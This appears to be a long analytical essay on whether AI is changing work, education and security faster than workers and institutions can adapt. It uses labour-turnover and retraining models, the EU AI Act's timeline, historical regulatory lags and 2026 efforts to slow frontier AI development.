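In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He allowed up to five years because firms take time to adopt AI, though he suspected the models would be able to do most jobs much sooner.

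### Gates on the move from farm to office

Gates (2026) argues in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* that people with the least money need the most time to prepare, such as a worker on $20 an hour who loses their job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. He has always wanted innovation to go faster, but with AI he would like the benefits to come quickly and the problems to come late, though he expects both to come at the same time.

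He is not reassured by the American move from farm to office work, because it took generations and created jobs that needed human thought. He also expects most jobs that AI creates to require skills that take many years to learn.

The number of generations matters because a family could leave farming without any farmer having to retrain. The parents kept the farm until they were old, and the children took other jobs. Gates doubts that employers will wait for workers to retire before replacing them with AI. Once one company uses AI to cut its costs and prices, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers.

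### How much change can retirement absorb?

Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of the people in an occupation retire or change careers each year, and employers hire nobody to replace them. Real rates differ between occupations. The share of workers left after *t* years is 0.97^*t*, or about 40 percent after 30 years, so the occupation shrinks by about 60 percent without any dismissals.

To halve in ten years, the occupation would have to shrink by 6.7 percent a year, so employers would have to dismiss another 3.7 percent of their remaining staff each year. The table shows the result for an occupation that starts with 100,000 people.

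| Time taken to halve | Yearly fall | People who leave anyway | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3.0% | 50,000 | none |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 44,000 | 6,000 |
| 15 years | 4.5% | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 12,000 | 38,000 |

If employers waited until the end of the tenth year to dismiss anyone, more people would have left by then, and dismissals would fall from 28,000 to 24,000. Either way, dismissals would account for about half of the lost jobs.

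Halving the occupation in ten years instead of 20 more than quadruples dismissals, but halving it in five years instead of ten adds only about 40 percent. Speed therefore matters most when the occupation is shrinking at close to the rate at which people would leave anyway. Handloom weaving shrank by about 5.6 percent a year between 1820 and 1850, well above the 3 percent leaving rate assumed here.

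The number of dismissals depends heavily on the exit rate. If 5 percent of workers left each year, halving the occupation in ten years would take fewer than 13,000 dismissals. But people may leave less often when other jobs are scarce, so the exit rate could fall when more exits are needed to avoid dismissals.

A hiring freeze protects people who already have jobs at the expense of young people who want to enter the occupation. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior work teaches people the skills they need for senior work, so automating it may disrupt how they gain experience. An employer who hires no beginners for ten years will later struggle to find experienced workers.

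### What happens when retraining is full?

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, shows how speed alone could cause lasting harm. In his model, workers who lose routine jobs go into retraining, which can take only a limited number of people at a time. Faster adoption of AI doesn't change how many people lose their jobs, but it concentrates the losses in a shorter period. Retraining then fills up, and some people become discouraged and leave the workforce for good.

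In a simplified example with invented numbers, a new technology puts 100,000 people out of work, courses can retrain 10,000 a year, and a tenth of those waiting for a place give up each year. If the job losses are spread evenly over ten years, everyone gets a place. If they are spread over five years, about 17,000 people give up, and over two years about 25,000 do.

In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, described earlier, paid hours fell sharply after a sudden improvement in AI but later recovered fully. In Levy Yeyati's model, some of the damage is permanent because the people who gave up don't return. Total employment could still recover as young people started work, so Amodei's concession may be right about the labour market as a whole but wrong about many individual workers.

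The result depends on retraining capacity being fixed. If colleges could add places as quickly as people applied, no queue would form. The model also assumes that retraining leads to work, which Amodei's argument about breadth puts in doubt.

### Fast and slow transitions

How quickly workers can move also depends on the technology. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computing and communications after 1980. It uses census data on men aged 16 to 64 to measure how employment and wages changed in the occupations each technology affected most.

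| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computing, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative employment in the affected occupations | Rose quickly by 1920 | Rose slowly, mostly after 2000 |
| Relative wages | Changed little | Rose quickly between 1980 and 2000 |
| Who moved into them | Older and younger workers | Only younger workers |
| Skills needed | Closer to those of existing jobs | Further from those of existing jobs |

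Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast to skill specificity, which is how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those used elsewhere in the economy. A craftsman in 1900 could learn to operate factory machinery fairly easily, but few experienced workers in 1980 had skills close to those needed to write software.

Their model has two kinds of job, one of which a new technology makes more productive. Employers then want more workers in those jobs, so wages there rise. In simplified form, each generation responds as follows:

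shift towards the improved jobs = *a* × (rise in their relative wage now) + *b* × (rise in their relative wage over a working life, as seen on entering the workforce)

Here *a* measures how easily people can move between the two kinds of job with the skills they have, so it is low when skill specificity is high. The parameter *b* measures how easily young people can choose different skills before they start work. If *a* is zero, people already in work do not move between the two kinds of job, and the change happens only as new generations enter the workforce. With the 3 percent turnover used above, newcomers make up only 26 percent of the workforce after ten years and 46 percent after 20.

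The model reproduces the slow transition to computing when *a* is zero, and the faster transition in manufacturing when *a* is higher and everything else is unchanged. This is encouraging, but two episodes are a small test.

The model supports the premise that people can adapt only at a limited rate, and it implies that the limit differs between technologies. It does not show that a sudden change does more harm than a gradual one, because technology in the model always improves in a single step. Slow adjustment by workers reduces the benefits in the model, since consumption takes longer to rise and the gains go mostly to later generations. Raising *a* from zero to three cuts this loss by a third. The model also deals mainly with jobs that a technology makes more valuable, while Amodei and Gates worry about jobs that it removes.

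Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) suggest that workers could adapt to language models faster than they did to computing, because people can use the models with the skills they already have. More advanced AI might need specialised skills, and then the transition would depend on young people, as it did with computing. Gates's prediction that new jobs will take years to learn would be consistent with this slower transition.

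Very fast change could also make it harder for young people to adapt through the skills they choose. In the model, people starting work know how wages will develop when they choose their skills. But if the most useful skills change during a degree, choosing the right degree is partly luck. For example, a student who began a four-year programming degree in autumn 2022 did so before ChatGPT was released and graduated in 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at some companies.

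### Schools, evidence and security

Schools adapt slowly for similar reasons. A child who started school at five in 2022 will be 18 in 2035, and a school usually needs several years to learn whether a new way of teaching works. Gates cites a preliminary study in which people who used AI more were worse at critical thinking, especially if they were young. People who dislike difficult thinking may use AI more, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. But if AI did cause it, many pupils would finish school before teachers had worked out which uses to avoid.

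In Hindustan Times, Gates calls this "the worst possible time" to lose critical thinking, because people now need it to recognise false information. People take many years to form habits about which evidence to trust. Until recently, anyone who heard a relative's voice on the phone had good reason to believe it was them. AI can now imitate voices convincingly, and fraudsters benefit from the old habit until people learn new ones, such as hanging up and calling back. People can also become too suspicious and dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

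Computer security is a clearer example of how the gap between two rates of change can matter more than how fast either one is. Gates says the best security experts he knows are alarmed because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix weaknesses. Suppose attackers find 100 weaknesses a month and defenders fix 100. If AI doubles the number found immediately but doubles the number fixed only a year later, 1,200 unfixed weaknesses build up, and they remain until defenders fix more than attackers find. If both numbers doubled at the same time, no backlog would build up, however sudden the change.

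### Technological shocks and future shock

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026), Gabe and Shimi argue that people find the destructive uses of a new technology first, because destroying is physically easier than building. The result is a shock, a period in which society doesn't yet know how to handle those uses. Society gradually learns to do so through laws, customs and treaties, so the lasting effect of a technology is rarely negative overall.

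Gabe and Shimi's main example is nuclear technology. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, about a decade before nuclear power stations supplied electricity to the public. No country has used the weapons in war since, and nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. Gabe and Shimi think societies have recently become worse at absorbing shocks, partly because technology is developing faster and partly because institutions have become weaker and more rigid.

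Destructive uses of a technology don't always come first. The fact that destroying something is often easier than making it doesn't determine what inventors work on. Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines, and doctors were using X-rays to examine patients within months of their discovery in 1895. Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power largely because governments at war paid for them.

Even if that claim is wrong, faster change could be harder to manage because new technologies may arrive before society has absorbed the earlier ones. If society needs 20 years to absorb each technology and one arrives every 20 years, it deals with one at a time. If one arrives every five years, the same politicians, judges and teachers have to deal with four at once, even if none is more dangerous than before.

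Alvin Toffler, an American writer, applied a similar idea to individuals in his 1970 book *Future Shock*. He argued that the rate of change affects people separately from its direction, so even welcome changes can overwhelm them if too many come at once. He compared the result to the culture shock travellers feel abroad, except that people with future shock cannot go home.

Toffler drew on research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored life events by how much adjustment they required. The death of a spouse scored 100 and marriage 50. People with high totals were more likely to fall ill afterwards, but the link was weak, and the list covered personal events, not new technologies. Toffler's warning of widespread breakdown also fits poorly with how people have coped since 1970. The weaker claim that rapid change puts people under strain is more plausible.

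### Have societies always recovered?

The most obvious reply to all these arguments is that societies have recovered from earlier technological changes. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates that technology has transformed about a fifth of the economy every 30 years since 1870. Every generation in the richest countries has therefore lived through large economic changes, and most of their descendants became far better off.

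But a fifth in 30 years is only about 0.7 percent a year, well below the 3 percent turnover in the earlier example. If AI transformed a fifth of the economy in ten years, the rate would be 2.2 percent, and turnover could still absorb a change spread evenly across occupations. If it took three years, the rate would be 7.2 percent, more than turnover could absorb. Changes usually hit some occupations much harder than others, so these averages understate the difficulty. Still, they suggest that past recoveries are good evidence about a transition that takes decades and weaker evidence about one that takes a few years.

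Early job losses can also make the future look worse than it will be. According to *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, an earlier version of the work by Adão and colleagues, extrapolating from short-run changes can mislead because young people go on to learn new skills.

Amodei answers the argument from history by saying that earlier technologies replaced only a small part of what people can do. He also doubts that physical work would be safe, because AI may speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch. Comparative advantage might also protect jobs, because even if AI were better than people at everything, it could still make economic sense to give people the tasks at which they are least far behind. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small cost of dealing with people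 could outweigh the gain, and wages could be very low. These replies concern how much AI will be able to do, so slowing it down would only delay the problem.

### When lower prices create more work

Automation can increase employment if it makes a product cheap enough. Economists call a version of this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Suppose AI doubles what each worker can produce and the price halves. Employment rises by half if customers buy three times as much, but falls by a quarter if they buy only one and a half times as much.

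Customers also need time to respond. They may eventually buy three times as much, but only 1.3 times as much in the first year. If firms immediately adopt a technology that doubles output per worker and adjust their staff to match sales, employment falls by 35 percent before it eventually rises to 50 percent above its original level. Gradual adoption would give demand time to keep up. Rising demand is therefore a good argument against expecting permanent job losses, but it answers only part of the concern about a fast transition.

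### What would a slower transition cost?

Faster change also brings benefits sooner. If a new treatment could save 100,000 lives a year, a five-year delay would lead to 500,000 preventable deaths. Amodei suggests that AI could sustain economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent, output would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, but only 1.2 times as large at 2 percent. Gates writes that software already helps medical teams detect strokes in nearly 2,000 American hospitals. He expects farmers in poor countries to get better advice than the richest farmers have today.

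Faster growth would also make it easier to compensate people who lose their jobs. If labour receives about 60 percent of national income and a tenth of workers lose average-paying jobs, replacing their full pay would cost about 6 percent of output. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would add that much output in about seven months, while one growing at 2 percent would take about three years.

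The money would still have to reach the people who lose their jobs. A clerk who loses hers at 55 may benefit from cheaper medical advice and still be unable to pay her rent. Gates expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need help. He proposes taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, partly to pay for retraining and partly to slow the replacement of workers. The taxes would spare uses such as health care and education. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he would also reserve some jobs for people, including those whose holders are unlikely to find other work.

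According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Gates thinks the benefits of AI are "moving a bit slowly" while most of the harms are imminent. He is therefore asking for some uses to spread faster than others. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but doesn't expect one. If he is right about the timing, the argument that faster progress could save lives is still a strong reason not to slow medical uses, but a weaker reason not to slow harmful ones.

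### Could AI help people adapt?

A language model can explain accounting or electrical wiring to someone who has lost a job, whereas looms and steam engines couldn't teach a weaver another trade. In Levy Yeyati's model, anything that let more people retrain at once would shorten the queue. Gates expects AI to simplify applications for health insurance, student grants and food aid, which could help people while they look for work. Amodei hopes AI will eventually help redesign markets so that they work for everyone, and he regards his other proposals as ways to gain time until then.

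This help would have to arrive at about the same time as the job losses, and it would not remove every delay. An AI tutor could shorten the months a student nurse spends studying, but the student would still need supervised practice with patients, and hospitals have a limited number of training places. Gates also warns that AI may lead many people to learn less, even though it could help them learn more than ever. He favours AI tutors that explain new ideas freely but withhold answers when checking a pupil's understanding.

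## Can laws and public institutions keep up?

Laws usually follow a technology, but the delay varies widely. In 2024 American regulators ruled against automated calls with AI-generated voices 18 days after one such call imitated President Biden. Congress did not let a federal agency set safety standards for new cars until 58 years after Ford launched the Model T. Writers on technology and law have offered three main explanations for the delay.

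### Cultural lag, Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn described cultural lag in 1922. He observed that machines usually change before the laws, customs and beliefs that help people live with them. In the meantime, people follow rules that suited older conditions.

Ogburn's main example was compensation for American workers injured by machines. An injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could avoid payment by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had also been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. These rules did little harm while tools were simple and accidents few. To estimate when they became inadequate, Ogburn applied a later rate of one death per thousand workers to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870, which gave about 3,500 deaths a year. He concluded that the country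 began to need automatic compensation between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had it by 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

The starting date depends on a judgement about when the law should have changed, and Ogburn admitted that it was hard to determine. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts how critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective. Germany had similar machines and introduced workers' compensation in the 1880s, so the technology alone can't explain the American delay. Courts struck down several early state laws, but once some had survived, other states quickly followed. The number of states with compensation laws in force rose from none at the start of 1910 to 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920.

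David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. Later they can see the effects, but so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor who has written widely about it, explains it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). In 2009, the writer Larry Downes made the stronger claim that technology changes exponentially but legal systems change incrementally.

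The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it might not know which law to pass. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), however, Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem.

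Cultural lag covers families, schools and moral beliefs as well as law. The lag doesn't have to grow. Lawmakers fall further behind only if the technology keeps changing before they have responded to the last change, and they can partly avoid this by writing rules that don't depend on the details of the technology.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the pacing problem to AI that could transform society. They warn that governments may write bad rules if they act too early and lose their chance to act if they wait. To show that AI is unusually fast, they point out that earlier breakthroughs took decades to come into widespread use, while AI capabilities advance in months. But this compares how long old technologies took to spread with how quickly a new one improves, so it doesn't show how much less time lawmakers have.

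### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. General-purpose language models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended use.

Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released, but the European Parliament added detailed duties for the models behind them only in June 2023. The final act has a separate chapter on these models. A model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change this threshold without new legislation.

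If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, almost nothing in the law would have addressed ChatGPT. In this case, legislators learned something useful during the delay, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

The table counts OpenAI's whole-numbered generations, from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and leaves out intermediate models such as GPT-3.5 and o1.

| Step | Date | Time since proposal | Latest generation | New generations since proposal |
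|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | | GPT-3 | 0 |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | 2 years 2 months | GPT-4 | 1 |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months | GPT-4 | 1 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | GPT-4 | 1 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | GPT-4 | 1 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | GPT-4 | 1 |
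| Commission can fine their makers | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | GPT-5 | 2 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | GPT-6 or later | at least 3 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | GPT-6 or later | at least 3 |

GPT-5 was released five days after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and GPT-6 Astra was released a month after the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. Counting generations this way depends on how OpenAI names its models, and it understates how much the models changed. On METR's tests, the longest time horizon measured by August 2026 was at least 240 times GPT-4's.

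The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued that standards and guidelines had to be ready before the rules applied, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*. Several countries had also been late to set up the authorities that would enforce the act.

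The delay arose because technical committees and national governments missed their own deadlines for an existing law, and it had little to do with new models. But if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four and a half months, it will grow about 12-fold during the 16-month delay for high-risk uses.

The postponement left much of the act in place. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new powers for the EU's AI Office to investigate and inspect companies and to impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a breach continues. From December 2026, the package also bans systems for generating realistic intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

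Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished. But there is a large exception for high-risk systems already on sale before the relevant date. They fall under the act only if their maker later changes the design significantly, though stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using older hiring software for years after 2027.

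Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the package. She thinks the act regulates too much and that Brussels has only given itself more time without fixing this.

The number of model generations also makes the act look more outdated than it is. A duty to test hiring software makes sense whether the software uses a simple statistical formula or GPT-6, because an employer can discriminate against applicants with either. Rules tied to a particular technology, such as the threshold for training, are more likely to need revision.

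### How long did car safety take?

Some American states reacted quickly to cars. Connecticut set speed limits for them in 1901, seven years before Ford began selling the Model T. National rules for the cars themselves came much later:

- 1966: Congress authorised federal safety standards for new cars. By then about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads.
- 1968: Federal rules required seat belts in new cars.
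- 1984: New York became the first state to make most adults in the front seats wear them.
- 1998: Airbags became compulsory in all new passenger cars.

One reason 58 years passed between the Model T and the 1966 act is that carmakers and officials mostly blamed drivers for accidents. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, helped turn attention to car design, and Congress passed the act within a year.

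Roads had also become safer without the law. Deaths per mile driven fell by about three-quarters between the early 1920s and 1966, as states licensed drivers and built better roads, and have fallen by roughly another three-quarters since. Governments can therefore adapt a good deal during a long wait for one law, though thousands of people died in crashes that they would have survived with seat belts and better-designed cars.

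The EU's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the United States took nearly 60 years after the Model T to make seat belts compulsory. These are different jurisdictions, though, and the US Congress has passed no comparable law on AI.

The difference almost disappears when measured in product generations. Ford sold the Model T for 19 years, about a third of the 58 years, and at least three generations of OpenAI's models will have appeared between the EU's proposal and the start of its high-risk duties. The Model T was sold for an unusually long time, but the example shows how lawmakers can act within fewer years and still be slow relative to the products they regulate.

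### What did the attempts to slow AI in 2026 require?

If lawmakers can't speed up, companies or governments could slow the technology instead. Open letters have asked for this since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Neither that letter nor the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 had any legal force. In August, the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published tentative proposals for American rules on the pace of AI.

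Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Both companies had already paused some work after safety incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments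 for several weeks.

These were costly decisions, but the companies could reverse them at any time. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Investors may also make restraint harder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's registration statement for a stock market launch, dated 26 October, about six weeks after Amodei's essay.

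On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House also announced executive orders and a "Super Intelligence Task Force", according to the title of a law firm's client alert cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

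State laws bind companies more firmly. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and developers have had to register since November.

| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters | Nothing | Nobody |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | What each company decides | The company itself |
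| Promise of embedded evaluators | Access for outside evaluators | Nobody |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody |
| California's frontier AI law | A published safety framework, incident reports | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, plus registration | State authorities |

None of these measures sets a legal limit on how fast a company may improve its models. The state laws mainly give the public and officials more information, which could help them decide whether a limit is necessary. In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this finding mostly covers the months before Amodei's essay, so it doesn't show whether the September promises had any effect.

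### When is slower adoption better?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use an economic model to show why a society might choose to adopt a useful technology slowly. Their argument requires that the technology may turn out to be very harmful, that nobody knows yet whether it will, and that some of its users won't be able to give it up.

In the model, each part of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will cause a "disaster", which could mean mass unemployment or widespread cyberattacks as well as something worse. The longer people wait without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever come. If *μ* is the initial probability and a coming disaster has a chance *λ* of striking in any year, the probability after *t* years is

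*μ*e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*)

A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster risk of 20 percent and, if a disaster happens, an average wait of 20 years. They assume that half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table applies their formula to two rates of improvement for the new technology.

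| Years | Remaining risk of disaster | Sectors adopting, if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than the extra output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

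In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each use could correct this if regulators knew how dangerous each use was. A simpler policy is to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous sectors and allow it elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar idea behind the EU's high-risk category. They also suggest that schools may be unable to withdraw language models after discovering that the models harm learning.

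The 40 to 60 years are an illustration, not a recommended timetable. They depend heavily on how soon a hidden danger would become apparent. If a disaster took an average of two years to appear instead of 20, and nothing else changed, all sectors could adopt the slower-improving technology within about 12 years. Better monitoring could therefore justify faster adoption.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2025), cited in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), showed that if people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption can be better, especially when they can reverse it. With language models, people seem likely to discover some harms before use and others only through it. Testers can find security weaknesses before release, but people can learn how ten years of chatbot use affects a child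 only after children have used chatbots that long.

### The case against slowing down

One objection to slowing down is that a delay would lead to deaths and lost income. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom an unreleased treatment would have saved. Acemoglu and Lensman count lost output in their model but assume that it doesn't matter who loses it.

Rivalry between countries is harder to fit into such a model, which has a single planner for the whole economy. If one country slows down and another doesn't, the first loses some influence over the technology and remains exposed to much of the danger. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, so a team that fears losing has a reason to cut them. Rivalry therefore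 weakens the case for a country to slow down alone, but strengthens the case for countries to do so together if each can check that the others are complying.

Governments can also write rules before they understand the harm. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, limited road vehicles to four miles an hour and made someone walk ahead with a red flag. Lighter motor cars remained under such restrictions until 1896. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that caused cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. In later tests, about half of the chemicals caused cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress still left the rule unchanged until 1996, when it relaxed it for pesticide residues.

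Thierer makes a related complaint that calls for early control of new technologies rarely come with detailed plans. He expects societies to keep adjusting through trial and error. Collingridge favoured a similar approach, but on the condition that people build technologies in small, flexible steps so that mistakes stay easy to correct. Critics of regulation sometimes leave out this condition, and very fast adoption makes it harder to meet.

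### How quickly have institutions responded?

Several authorities have responded to language models and related systems within weeks or months. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added privacy information and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. China's interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch.

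The American ruling on AI-generated voices was even faster because it needed no new law. The Federal Communications Commission decided that a 1991 law against calls with "artificial" voices already covered them. Courts can also apply existing law to AI. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless false statements.

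The EU can also move quickly. It took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force but only about eight to postpone part of it and add new bans. Such differences suggest that the lag is not fixed, and that politics and existing powers matter at least as much as the time needed to write a law. They also mattered in the case of textile machines, which Parliament protected long before it protected the children who worked them.

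Quick responses have mostly dealt with harms that were easy to see and had an obvious culprit. If AI reduces the hiring of beginners across thousands of firms, no employer has clearly broken a law and no applicant can prove that AI was the reason they weren't hired. Existing laws that look adequate can also fail in practice. Under New York's old system of employers' liability, insurers paid in only about one of every eight injury cases reported to them. In Illinois, only 53 percent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years.

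Italy and the United States also acted quickly because each already had a regulator with suitable powers. Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, argues that governments should likewise prepare in advance for much more capable AI. He wants South Africa to test its economic policies against rapid automation and build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems before it needs either.
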